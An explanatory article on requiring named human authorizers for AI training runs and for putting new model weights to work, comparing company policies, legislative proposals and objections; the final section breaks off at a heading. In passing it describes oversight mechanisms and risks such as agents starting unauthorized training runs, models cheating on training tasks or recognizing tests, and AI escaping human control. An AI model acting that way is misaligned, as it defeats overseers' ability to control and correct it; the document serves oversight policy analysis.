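# Human authorization of AI training runs and of new model weights as a limit on AI self-improvement

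## What does the rule require, and which steps of model development does it gate?

Human authorization of training runs and new weights is a rule for limiting how far AI systems can improve themselves. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. A training run is a computing job that changes them. Under the rule, AI systems may do research on AI, but a named person, the authorizer, must authorize each training run before it starts and each new set of weights before it is used. The authorizer is then accountable for the decision.

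The worry behind the rule is recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which AI helps build a better AI, which then helps build the next. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some companies use the term for any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others mean AI doing the whole job on its own. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the narrow sense, a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Recursive self-improvement in the broad sense has been happening for years, since developers have used one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

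The rule concerns loop closure, the degree to which the self-improvement cycle runs without a human decision. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish three degrees in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite judges the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. The rule keeps a developer at the middle degree and also requires a person to authorize training before it begins.

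### From research idea to released model

A simplified sequence of steps is enough to show where the gates go, although real model development is messier. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a catalogue of more than sixty AI research and development tasks by the research institute Epoch AI, does not sort the tasks by training stage, partly because training is far more complicated than one early phase and one late one.

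Work on a new model begins with ideas and small experiments. For example, a researcher who suspects that a different mix of data would help tries it on a model small enough to train with little compute. AI is already very good at parts of this work. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

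Ideas that survive go into a large run. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, which usually occupies many chips for weeks or longer. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scorer grades the attempts, and the job adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) write much of the code for these runs and increasingly monitor them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists monitoring runs among the uses of its coding agents that grew notably between January and August 2026.

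During a training run, the job saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. Engineers go back to a checkpoint when something breaks, and they choose among checkpoints when the run ends. Staff and AI agents then evaluate a checkpoint by testing what it can do and how it behaves. At this stage the new weights exist but are used only for testing.

Internal deployment begins when a company starts to use a model on its own work, including AI research. Public release comes later, if at all. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 were still unreleased in early November, and these models were behind much of the company's recent gain in speed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026)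 concludes that requirements that take effect only at public deployment do not address the risks of automated AI research.

### How much of the work AI already does

Most of the figures come from the companies themselves. The best known is from Anthropic's September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. AI either collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work.

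Anthropic took the term "leads" from a scale on which Epoch AI rates tasks from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works end to end with little or no human involvement). Level 3, "collaborates", means that AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. Level 4, "leads", means "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output. Anthropic places none of the work it measured at level 5. Epoch AI concedes that the scale is subjective. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can give this approval without understanding the output.

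Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. OpenAI instead compares agent labour with human labour, and reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. It also says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the same post reports that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced. OpenAI writes that its people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

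One outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had privileged access to the company's data and staff for this assessment. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control throughout. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized one of METR's conclusions by saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Readers cannot verify much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

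### Where the two gates stand

The launch gate is the requirement that a named person authorize a training run before it starts. It stands between the small experiments and the large run. The promotion gate is the requirement that a named person authorize new weights before they replace or join the models doing work. It stands between evaluation and internal deployment, well ahead of public release. In the simplified sequence the division of labour looks like this:

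| Stage | What AI may do without asking | What a named person must authorize |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and small experiments | Suggest ideas, write code, design experiments, analyse results | Nothing, for experiments below whatever size the rule exempts |
| Pretraining | Propose the run; once it is under way, watch it and diagnose faults | The start of the run (launch gate) |
| Reinforcement learning | The same | The start of the run, where it is a separate job (launch gate) |
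| Checkpoints and evaluation | Save copies, write and run tests, report the results | Nothing |
| Internal deployment | Prepare the switch to the new model | Putting the new weights to work (promotion gate) |
| Release | Prepare documentation and product code | Nothing more under this rule |

The first row is hard to apply because a small experiment that trains a small model also changes weights, and people disagree about where a run begins and how big it must be to count.

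The table sets no limit on how well AI may do the permitted work. A developer could comply even if every research task in Epoch AI's catalogue reached level 5, as long as people still authorized training runs and new model weights.

Suppose a company uses a model, A, throughout its research group. Agents running on A review the results of the last training run and find that the model learned little from a certain kind of mathematics problem. They devise a new way of scoring answers, test it on small models, and find that it works. They then write a proposal for a new training run, stating which weights it would start from, what data and scoring it would use, how many chips it would need and for how long, and what would justify stopping it. The rule doesn't require human approval for any of these steps.

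The proposal now goes to the authorizer at the launch gate, who can sign it, refuse it or send it back with questions. If she refuses, A's agents may go on experimenting and return with a better proposal, but they may not start the job themselves. If she signs, the job runs for a month while agents watch it and report faults, and it produces a new set of weights, B. Agents then test B and write up what they find.

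Even if B is a much better researcher than A, it does no research until an authorizer signs off at the promotion gate. This decision rests on better information than the launch decision did, because the authorizer can judge test results from the finished model instead of only a plan. If the answer is no, B stays in storage and A continues its work. If it is yes, B takes over A's work and may soon propose a run to produce C. One full cycle therefore requires two human approvals, one at the launch gate before A's design can be trained into B, and one at the promotion gate before B can work on C.

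### Two alternatives: approve everything, or ban the work

A stricter developer could require a person to approve every action an AI agent takes. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. At ten seconds per decision, approving a billion of them would take about 2.8 million hours, or a month of full-time work for some 17,000 people, and anyone approving such a stream of actions would soon be clicking without reading. According to Mint, Anthropic instead passes every action through an automated monitor before execution, which blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person. The company with the most detailed public figures therefore already relies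 on sampling rather than human approval of every action.

A stricter rule would forbid AI to do AI research. This would give more protection than requiring human authorization for training runs and new weights, because it would limit the speed of research as well as AI's autonomy. The doubling of pace that METR measured happened while people were still in control, so human control over the big decisions does not by itself keep research slow. But at a company where AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development, a ban would affect nearly all daily work. It would also have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming, which makes up much of the work in question.

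A ban would also stop AI from doing safety research. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In roughly a week, two human researchers had recovered about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The result is modest evidence, because it did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models and humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI both want more work of this kind, which the two-gate rule would allow.

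### The case for the rule

Human attention is getting scarcer relative to the work of AI development. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. A developer then has to choose what people review, and large training runs and changes of working model are very good choices, partly because they are rare. If each of the three unreleased Anthropic models had needed one approval to launch training and one to promote the model, the company would have needed six signatures, compared with a billion agent decisions in August alone. Large training runs also use a lot of computing power, which OpenAI says may limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease. A company about to commit a large part of its chips for weeks can spare a few hours for someone to review the decision first.

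Training runs and new model weights also leave records. A large run has to be submitted to a cluster, draws on a budget and writes checkpoints to storage, and a new model can't be used until a person or program loads its weights onto servers. An auditor could compare these records with the signed approvals, but an agent's clever idea leaves no comparable record.

Anthropic reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them in choosing goals. Deciding whether to train a given model, or to trust it with the next round of research, is a choice about goals, which is another reason to leave it to people. This human advantage may not last. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what they would have done next. A Claude judge preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's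 choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for that of April 2026. The trend is upward, but the scores do not show that the models have better judgement in general, because Anthropic picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement. Even if the human advantage disappeared, accountability would still be a reason for human authorization, because a person can answer for a decision in a way that a model cannot.

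Adopting the rule now would also require little change, if OpenAI's description of its own practice is right. People there already decide whether to scale and whether to deploy. The rule would identify who is responsible for those decisions and keep people making them even after it becomes technically possible and commercially tempting to hand them over to AI systems.

The weakest premise is that training runs are few. This is true of large runs, but one of Anthropic's examples of Claude's usefulness involves a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. If each of those jobs needed authorization, the authorizer would be back in the position of someone who approves every action. The rule is therefore practical only if it exempts most of the jobs that change weights, which assumes that the exempted jobs do not matter much.

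## Who has proposed human approval for AI self-improvement, and what do the texts say?

The demand for human approval goes back at least to 2024, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a forum of scientists from several countries, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line. Under this red line, as Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) report in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without "explicit human approval and assistance".

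Requiring human approval is different from requiring human assistance. Suppose again that a company's model A designs its successor, B. If A's agents plan the run, write the code, watch the training and test the result, and a person signs off twice, that person has approved the improvement but hardly assisted in it. The two-gate rule permits this, but the red line, read literally, forbids it because it requires assistance as well as approval.

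The word "able" makes the red line stricter still. A developer would cross it by building a system that could improve itself without permission, even if the system never did. Preventing that would take technical barriers, such as blocking agents' access to the credentials that start a training job, because a written policy would not be enough. Clymer and colleagues also give a weaker version, in which no AI system should be "allowed" to improve itself without approval. A company policy could satisfy that version.

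Neither version settles who may approve, at which step, or on what evidence.

### Two thresholds and four minimum measures

Clymer and colleagues, who work at American, Canadian and Chinese institutions, noted the same gap in April 2025, writing that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". They held a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. The group generally agreed on two capability thresholds and on four safeguards that developers should have ready before AI crosses them, but it did not settle on criteria for approval.

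A lab reaches the first threshold when AI agents automate most of its research and engineering. The test is whether the lab would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents for software research than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and they should not let AI judge the safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust the AI. They should also have tools to detect when AI agents grossly misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorized training runs.

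AI reaches the second threshold when agents could quickly develop catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help. Clymer and colleagues define these terms roughly. "Quickly" means within about a year, and "catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. "Little computing power" means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training at the time, and "little human help" means no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. AI may never cross this threshold, but before it does, developers should be rapidly telling their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research. They should also have secured their critical software against thieves, insiders and the AI systems themselves.

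METR's benchmark comparison allows only a rough guess about the first threshold, because benchmark progress is not the same as research productivity. If AI accounts for most of the near-doubling in Anthropic's pace, giving up AI might slow the company by somewhat less than half. Laying off half the researchers would probably also slow it by less than half, because computing power limits research too. Anthropic may therefore be close to the threshold or past it.

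None of the four safeguards requires anyone's approval. The one on computing power presupposes approval, though, because a developer needs a record of authorized runs to recognize an unauthorized one. The one on understanding describes what an authorizer would need to decide well. Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a lab that crosses one has no duty to stop. They add that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a developer that began when they published would still be preparing in the spring of 2027.

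### OpenAI's rules for its own models

The most detailed procedure for approving a run is in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, shortly after the company paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those engineers produce in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

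*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. After the safety case is complete, one person writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to a group of senior leaders that includes the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any member of the group can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly accountable for the safety case and for how any incident is handled, and safety counts in performance reviews.

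Approval can also lapse. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If staff find a problem that may invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, they must start a plan for pausing every run it affects.

This comes close to a launch gate. OpenAI specifies by job title who decides, and one leader is accountable for each run. A run seems to need explicit approval, although a veto could in principle let it go ahead if nobody objected. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi (the newsletter of the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz), outlines the guidelines and lists this step as "approvals by senior leadership".

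The timing of the approval is less clear. OpenAI's own sentence refers to continuing a run, while 卜 reports a requirement that also applies to starting one. If the documentation were due only before a run continued, training could begin without it, and the launch approval would in effect come partway through the run.

The safety case has to cover three kinds of protection: training that discourages bad behaviour, containment in a sandbox (a sealed computing environment), and live monitoring. For the first, staff and AI agents review the training data and repair tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and should set levels at which this recognition blocks further progress. Developers should also attack their own sandboxes using checkpoints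 from frontier runs, after a safety analysis. Requiring that analysis is stricter than the simple two-gate rule, which lets staff test a new checkpoint without asking anyone.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They do not apply to pretraining or, as The Indian Express notes, to internal deployment or release. OpenAI addressed internal deployment and release on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

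The review before internal deployment is a promotion gate, or nearly one. OpenAI defines internal deployment as employees using models for practical work, but its research stage already includes training models, testing them and using them in sandboxes. If agents running on new weights do AI research inside a sandbox, that work might count as part of the research stage. B could then help design C before anyone had reviewed B's promotion.

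Mowshowitz says that the September guidelines would be "miles ahead" of present practice if OpenAI fully carried them out, but he doubts that they would be enough. He would like the board and members of the technical staff to hold vetoes too, because three senior managers are a narrow group. He also quotes Sean Heelan's objection that OpenAI starts from the position that its reinforcement learning must happen and then tries to keep incidents down. Heelan thinks the public is entitled to expect a developer to guarantee that training will not interfere with anyone else's systems, and not to train until it can. Under that rule, the authorizer would have to refuse any run whose safety nobody could guarantee, however good the documentation was.

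### What the companies want from the law

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined five principles for possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The law would also set a speed limit that rules out full recursive self-improvement and would govern the pace of frontier AI more generally.

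The first requirement is risk assessment, which Amodei notes Anthropic has long supported for commercially released models. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi strongly supports the call for independent audits of the resulting reports, but asks who would audit them, who would decide what they must contain, and who would judge whether they are good enough. A risk assessment provides evidence for a decision, but it becomes part of an approval requirement only if someone must accept it before the work continues.

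Mowshowitz also worries that a company could meet such a requirement formally without serving its purpose. He doesn't know how to specify a risk report that a reluctant developer couldn't easily game, and he accuses Anthropic of having already written one safety document for California's AI law, SB 53, and another that it actually follows. If he is right, an authorizer who reads only the legally required report may be getting the less informative one.

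Anthropic's earlier proposals concentrated on release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), the company asked for a government power to "block or deter" deployment of models that carry a serious risk of catastrophe. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, outside testers would examine four areas of risk, one of them automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. A model can do a lot of AI research in six months without being released, so the power to block deployment would be a promotion gate only if deployment included internal use.

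The November essay comes closer to addressing internal use. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work, and that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the period. Unlike a promotion gate, the waiting period ends by itself, so the model may start work on its successors without any further decision unless the agency steps in.

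OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) describes industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. Developers would show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI proposes to judge where models stand relative to the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

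A gate of this kind would require a decision only when a model was about to cross a limit, so the authorizer would not have to review most routine runs. But the gate would depend on how progress toward the limit is measured. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could use reasoning techniques to make a model much better at research while barely changing its perplexity. InfoCom also reports that OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

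Anthropic and OpenAI both reject fully closing the self-improvement loop for now. Amodei calls it "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote in September that developers should not pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely", and that the choice must rest partly on informed democratic decisions.

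### The bills in Congress

American legislators have proposed giving the decision to the government. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, described his Human Control Over AI Act in late September 2026, before introducing it. Stan (2026) reports in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI* that the bill would prohibit models that recursively self-improve. It would also prohibit models from independently altering their basic goals or the controls that contain them and shut them down. The ban would end only once federal safeguards were in place and an agency had given its approval.

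Under Khanna's plan, developers would need a license from the new agency before training a system and another before deploying it. Independent auditors inside each frontier laboratory would report directly to the agency. Employees who disable safeguards, and anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorized system, would face criminal penalties.

The ban's effect on current practice depends on what "recursively self-improve" means. At Anthropic, AI already leads about a quarter of the research on future models, under human supervision. If the phrase covers that work, the bill would stop it until the agency approved. If it covers only a system that builds its successor without people, the ban would change little today, and the bill's effect would come mainly from its licences.

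Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further. Their legislation, unveiled on 23 September, would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" abilities, including deceiving humans and modifying their own functions. The legislation would pause development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit a plan before development and obtain final approval before public deployment.

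As described, the plan would require a company to get the department's approval before it built a model and again before it released one. Unless the department's rules said otherwise, a model that never went on sale could work on its successors without a second approval. The ban on systems that can modify their own functions might close part of this gap, but a model that designs a different model has not obviously modified itself.

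The Senate bill is S. 5493 and the House bill is H.R. 10538. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, they lapse and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. The new Congress would be friendlier to the bills, since Democrats take control that month, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court for an emergency order to halt development of ChatGPT until OpenAI has guardrails approved by a third party, thezvi reports. Some commentators doubt that the request can survive a free-speech defence.

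The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, wants limits on recursive self-improvement but does not specify a procedure. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, its policy director, Mark Brakel (2026), urged countries on 28 September to press companies to limit the practice until researchers have made it safe. He also called for binding, independent oversight and opposed any shield from liability. He did not mention approval of training runs or say who would authorize them.

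### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What it gates | Who decides | Evidence | If nobody decides | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 red line | Any AI self-improvement; no particular step | A human, not further specified | Not specified | No improvement | No |
| Clymer and colleagues | Nothing; developers should detect unauthorized runs | No one | The developer's own understanding of training and tests | Work continues | No |
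| OpenAI, September guidelines | Launch or continuation of frontier reinforcement learning | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Safety case and dissent report | The run waits; an unanswered priority alert pauses it | Company guidelines, still being put into practice |
| OpenAI, 18 November | Internal use and release | A safety review, with board oversight | Tests of the model and its safeguards | The model stays at its stage | Company process |
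| OpenAI, 30 November | Building models beyond a capability limit | Left open | Proof of sufficient safeguards, starting with monitoring | Development beyond the limit waits | No |
| Amodei | Internal use for AI research, through a waiting period | The law sets the period; an agency may extend it | Audited risk assessments, tests | The period ends and the model may start work | Only if Congress legislates; Anthropic applies a shorter period itself |
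| Khanna's bill | Self-improvement, training and deployment | A new federal agency | Set by the agency, with auditors inside the labs | The ban stays | Would bind, with criminal penalties |
| Sanders and Casar's bills | A plan before development; approval before release | A new federal department | The plan, plus whatever the rules require | The pause stays; no public release | Would bind |
| Brakel | Use of recursive self-improvement; no particular step | Governments, by pressing companies | Research that makes it safe | The limit stays | No, though he wants binding oversight |

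None of these proposals, as published or described by their sponsors, requires a named person to approve both the start of training and the use of new weights. OpenAI comes closest. Its two sets of rules together cover the launch of reinforcement learning and the move to internal use, but it identifies individual decision-makers only for the launch. To adopt the two-gate rule in full, it would have to extend the launch procedure to pretraining and make one person answerable for each move to internal use. Khanna's licences might also cover both steps, but an agency would hold the authority.

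Under most of the proposals, work would wait if no decision came. It would go ahead under Amodei's waiting period and under a federal testing scheme that the Institute for Security and Technology criticizes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The scheme would require developers to submit models before release to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The institute points out that such a check is only as strong as the agency's staff and tools. A company would have the same weakness if it let a run start whenever its authorizer failed to answer within, say, two days, because runs would then start without review when the authorizer was busy.

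### Objections from supporters of a ban and opponents of any limit

Supporters of a ban distrust the people who would give approval. Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, letting them build more advanced products is irresponsible. Casar says that voluntary commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry". The same objection applies to an authorizer employed by the developer and to OpenAI's three executives, but not to a government licence.

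Human authorization would not answer the critics' other complaint, that nobody knows enough to approve the work. Sanders calls it "fairly insane" that the industry doesn't know where AI may go next. OpenAI lends this argument some support by conceding that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be difficult to control if it far exceeded human understanding. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build such AI safely, or why the company would notice if it couldn't. If no available evidence could justify approval, an honest authorizer would always refuse, and a ban would have the same effect with less room for pressure.

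This is a strong argument against approving a fully autonomous research system, but a weaker one against approving the next ordinary run, because the authorizer can check how a similar predecessor behaved and what has changed since. However, a long series of ordinary runs that each make a small change could still end at the system that nobody should have approved. An authorizer who compares each model only with its predecessor would miss this.

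Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. Mowshowitz replies that America's lead over China is large enough to make the first point less pressing, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

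Opponents of limits fear the regulator more than the developer. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects companies with large legal teams to end up writing the rules meant for them and shutting out newcomers. Others point out that Amodei asked for a legal speed limit when Google had just released a run of strong models and was talking about early signs of recursive self-improvement.

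Le Pogam's objection applies most strongly to the licensing bills, because an agency that can refuse a training run has great power over the developer. Exempting smaller developers, as Anthropic's June framework does, protects newcomers only until they grow. Leaving approval to someone inside the company gives officials no such power, but supporters of a ban trust that arrangement least. Any choice of authorizer will therefore strengthen either Le Pogam's objection or theirs.

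President Trump objects on competitive grounds. In September he told the UN General Assembly that he opposes a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he has said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Casar reports similar resistance to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. This is a serious argument against an open-ended pause, during which a developer could lose its lead. It is weaker against a requirement that someone read and sign a safety case before a training run that will take weeks, unless that person often refuses.

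## What counts as a training run, and what counts as adopting new weights?

A job that will occupy thousands of chips for weeks is clearly a training run. Most jobs that change weights are much smaller, and how well the two-gate rule works depends on which of them need a signature. If the size threshold is too high, a developer can build a successor model without authorization, and if it is too low, the authorizer gets more requests than she has time to read. The promotion gate also needs a clear definition of adoption, because a company can store, test and use new weights long before it releases them, and any of these steps might count as adopting them.

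### Three tests for a training run

The simplest test for the launch gate is a compute threshold. A job needs authorization if it will use more than a set number of arithmetic operations, such as the 10^25 in Anthropic's June 2026 proposal. A purpose test would cover any run meant to produce a more capable model, and a blanket test would cover every job that changes weights.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning are the obvious cases, but developers also make new weights in other ways. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train and attach to a model without changing its original weights. Distillation trains a new model to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger one. Merging combines the weights of existing models, for instance by averaging them, and needs no training.

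| Job | Compute threshold (10^25 operations per job) | Purpose test | Blanket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a frontier model | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Reinforcement-learning run | Covered only if this stage alone is that large | Covered | Covered |
| Fine-tune | Almost never covered | Covered if the aim is capability, but not if it is a politer tone | Covered |
| Small adapter | Not covered | Same as a fine-tune | Covered |
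| Distilled model | Rarely covered, because the teacher's training was a separate job | Unclear: better than other models of its size, usually worse than its teacher | Covered |
| Merged model | Not covered | Covered if the aim is a better model | Covered only if combining weights counts as changing them |
| Hundreds of tiny experiments | Not covered | Unclear: each seeks a better result, but nobody keeps the models | Every one covered |

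A compute threshold is easy to apply, since engineers can estimate the operations before a job starts and an auditor can check the estimate against the chips and hours used. But as methods improve, the same amount of computing produces a better model, so a fixed threshold will exempt better and better models. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 chips for 168 hours, at a cost of about $43,000. The *Leaderboard* of nanochat, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's open-source project for training small language models, tracks how quickly users can match GPT-2. By 9 March 2026 the record was 1.80 hours on eight newer chips, down from 3.04 hours on the same kind of machine less than six weeks earlier.

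The purpose test fits the concern behind the rule better, but someone has to state the purpose, and if AI agents write the proposal, they will be the ones stating it. Even an honest description can mislead, because a fine-tune meant to teach a model the company's coding conventions may also make it a better researcher. Bodkin and colleagues face the same problem in deciding which pieces of research their proposed auditors should examine, and they define a piece by its "purpose and effect, not by the size". Adding effect would stop a developer from avoiding the rule by stating a modest purpose. But nobody knows a run's effect before it happens, so effect is a better criterion for the promotion gate, where test results are available.

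The blanket test still requires a definition of one update. Training changes the weights at every step, and a single three-hour nanochat run took 16,704 steps. A later record run processed twice as much text per step and took 7,226 steps. Nobody would want a signature for each step, so the blanket test has to apply to whole jobs, and engineers can run the same work as one job or as fifty.

### What a blanket test would demand

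Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is a small public tool that lets an AI agent run training experiments by itself. The agent edits one file of training code, trains a small language model for exactly five minutes, and checks whether the model predicts unseen text better than before. It keeps the change if the model improved, discards it otherwise, and starts again. The human writes only a file of instructions. On one chip, the agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 a night. VentureBeat describes an overnight run of 126 experiments that lowered the model's prediction error by about 3%.

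Karpathy also ran a private version of the tool for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training. He probably used more than one chip, since a single chip running 12 experiments an hour would finish only 576 in two days. The 20 changes sped up the training of a larger (but still small) model by 11%, which nanochat records as a drop from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

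Under a blanket test, the authorizer would have received 700 requests in two days, or about one every four minutes, day and night. At ten minutes per request, she would need 117 hours, or nearly three working weeks, to approve them all. Other projects could require many more approvals. Prime Intellect, an AI company that ran agents on a similar speed contest, published about 10,000 run logs. If each log stands for one run, approval at the same rate would take about 42 working weeks. Much of that reading would be tedious, because the company found that its agents were very good at tuning settings but struggled to come up with new ideas, and that one of them could spend hours trying variations on the same settings.

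A compute threshold errs in the other direction. One full run of the larger nanochat model took about 4.3 × 10^19 operations. The 700 experiments used a smaller model, but even if each had taken that much, the total would be 3 × 10^22, or 0.3% of a 10^25 threshold. The experiments would have needed no authorization, yet they made training noticeably faster, which is a problem for any rule that exempts such jobs.

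The problem is smaller than it looks, because the faster method had no effect on the larger model until someone used it to train that model. At a frontier company, that training run would need authorization before launch. The authorizer could then ask which changes came from automated experiments and whether a person understands them. It is also unclear how much of an 11% gain on a GPT-2-class model would carry over to a frontier model.

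The purpose test is hard to apply to autoresearch. In his instructions, Karpathy promises the user a log of experiments and "(hopefully) a better model", so on a literal reading every five-minute run is an attempt at a more capable model. But these models are disposable, and the user wants the knowledge gained from training them. Some small runs aren't meant to improve the model at all. Karpathy launched one nanochat run seven times with identical settings to see how much the score varied by chance.

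A more sensible arrangement is one signature for a whole batch of experiments, with a cap on total computing, a cap on the size of any model trained, and a ban on using the resulting weights for work. Autoresearch would suit this well, since each run has a fixed length and the agent edits only one file. The authorizer would read the instructions instead of 700 requests, but a person might not have written those instructions. In a post that Tan reproduces in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, Karpathy says that his instruction file was "90% AI written". He also advises users to disable all the agent's permissions before starting it, so the cluster, rather than the agent, would have to enforce the caps.

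### Can a precise line track the risk?

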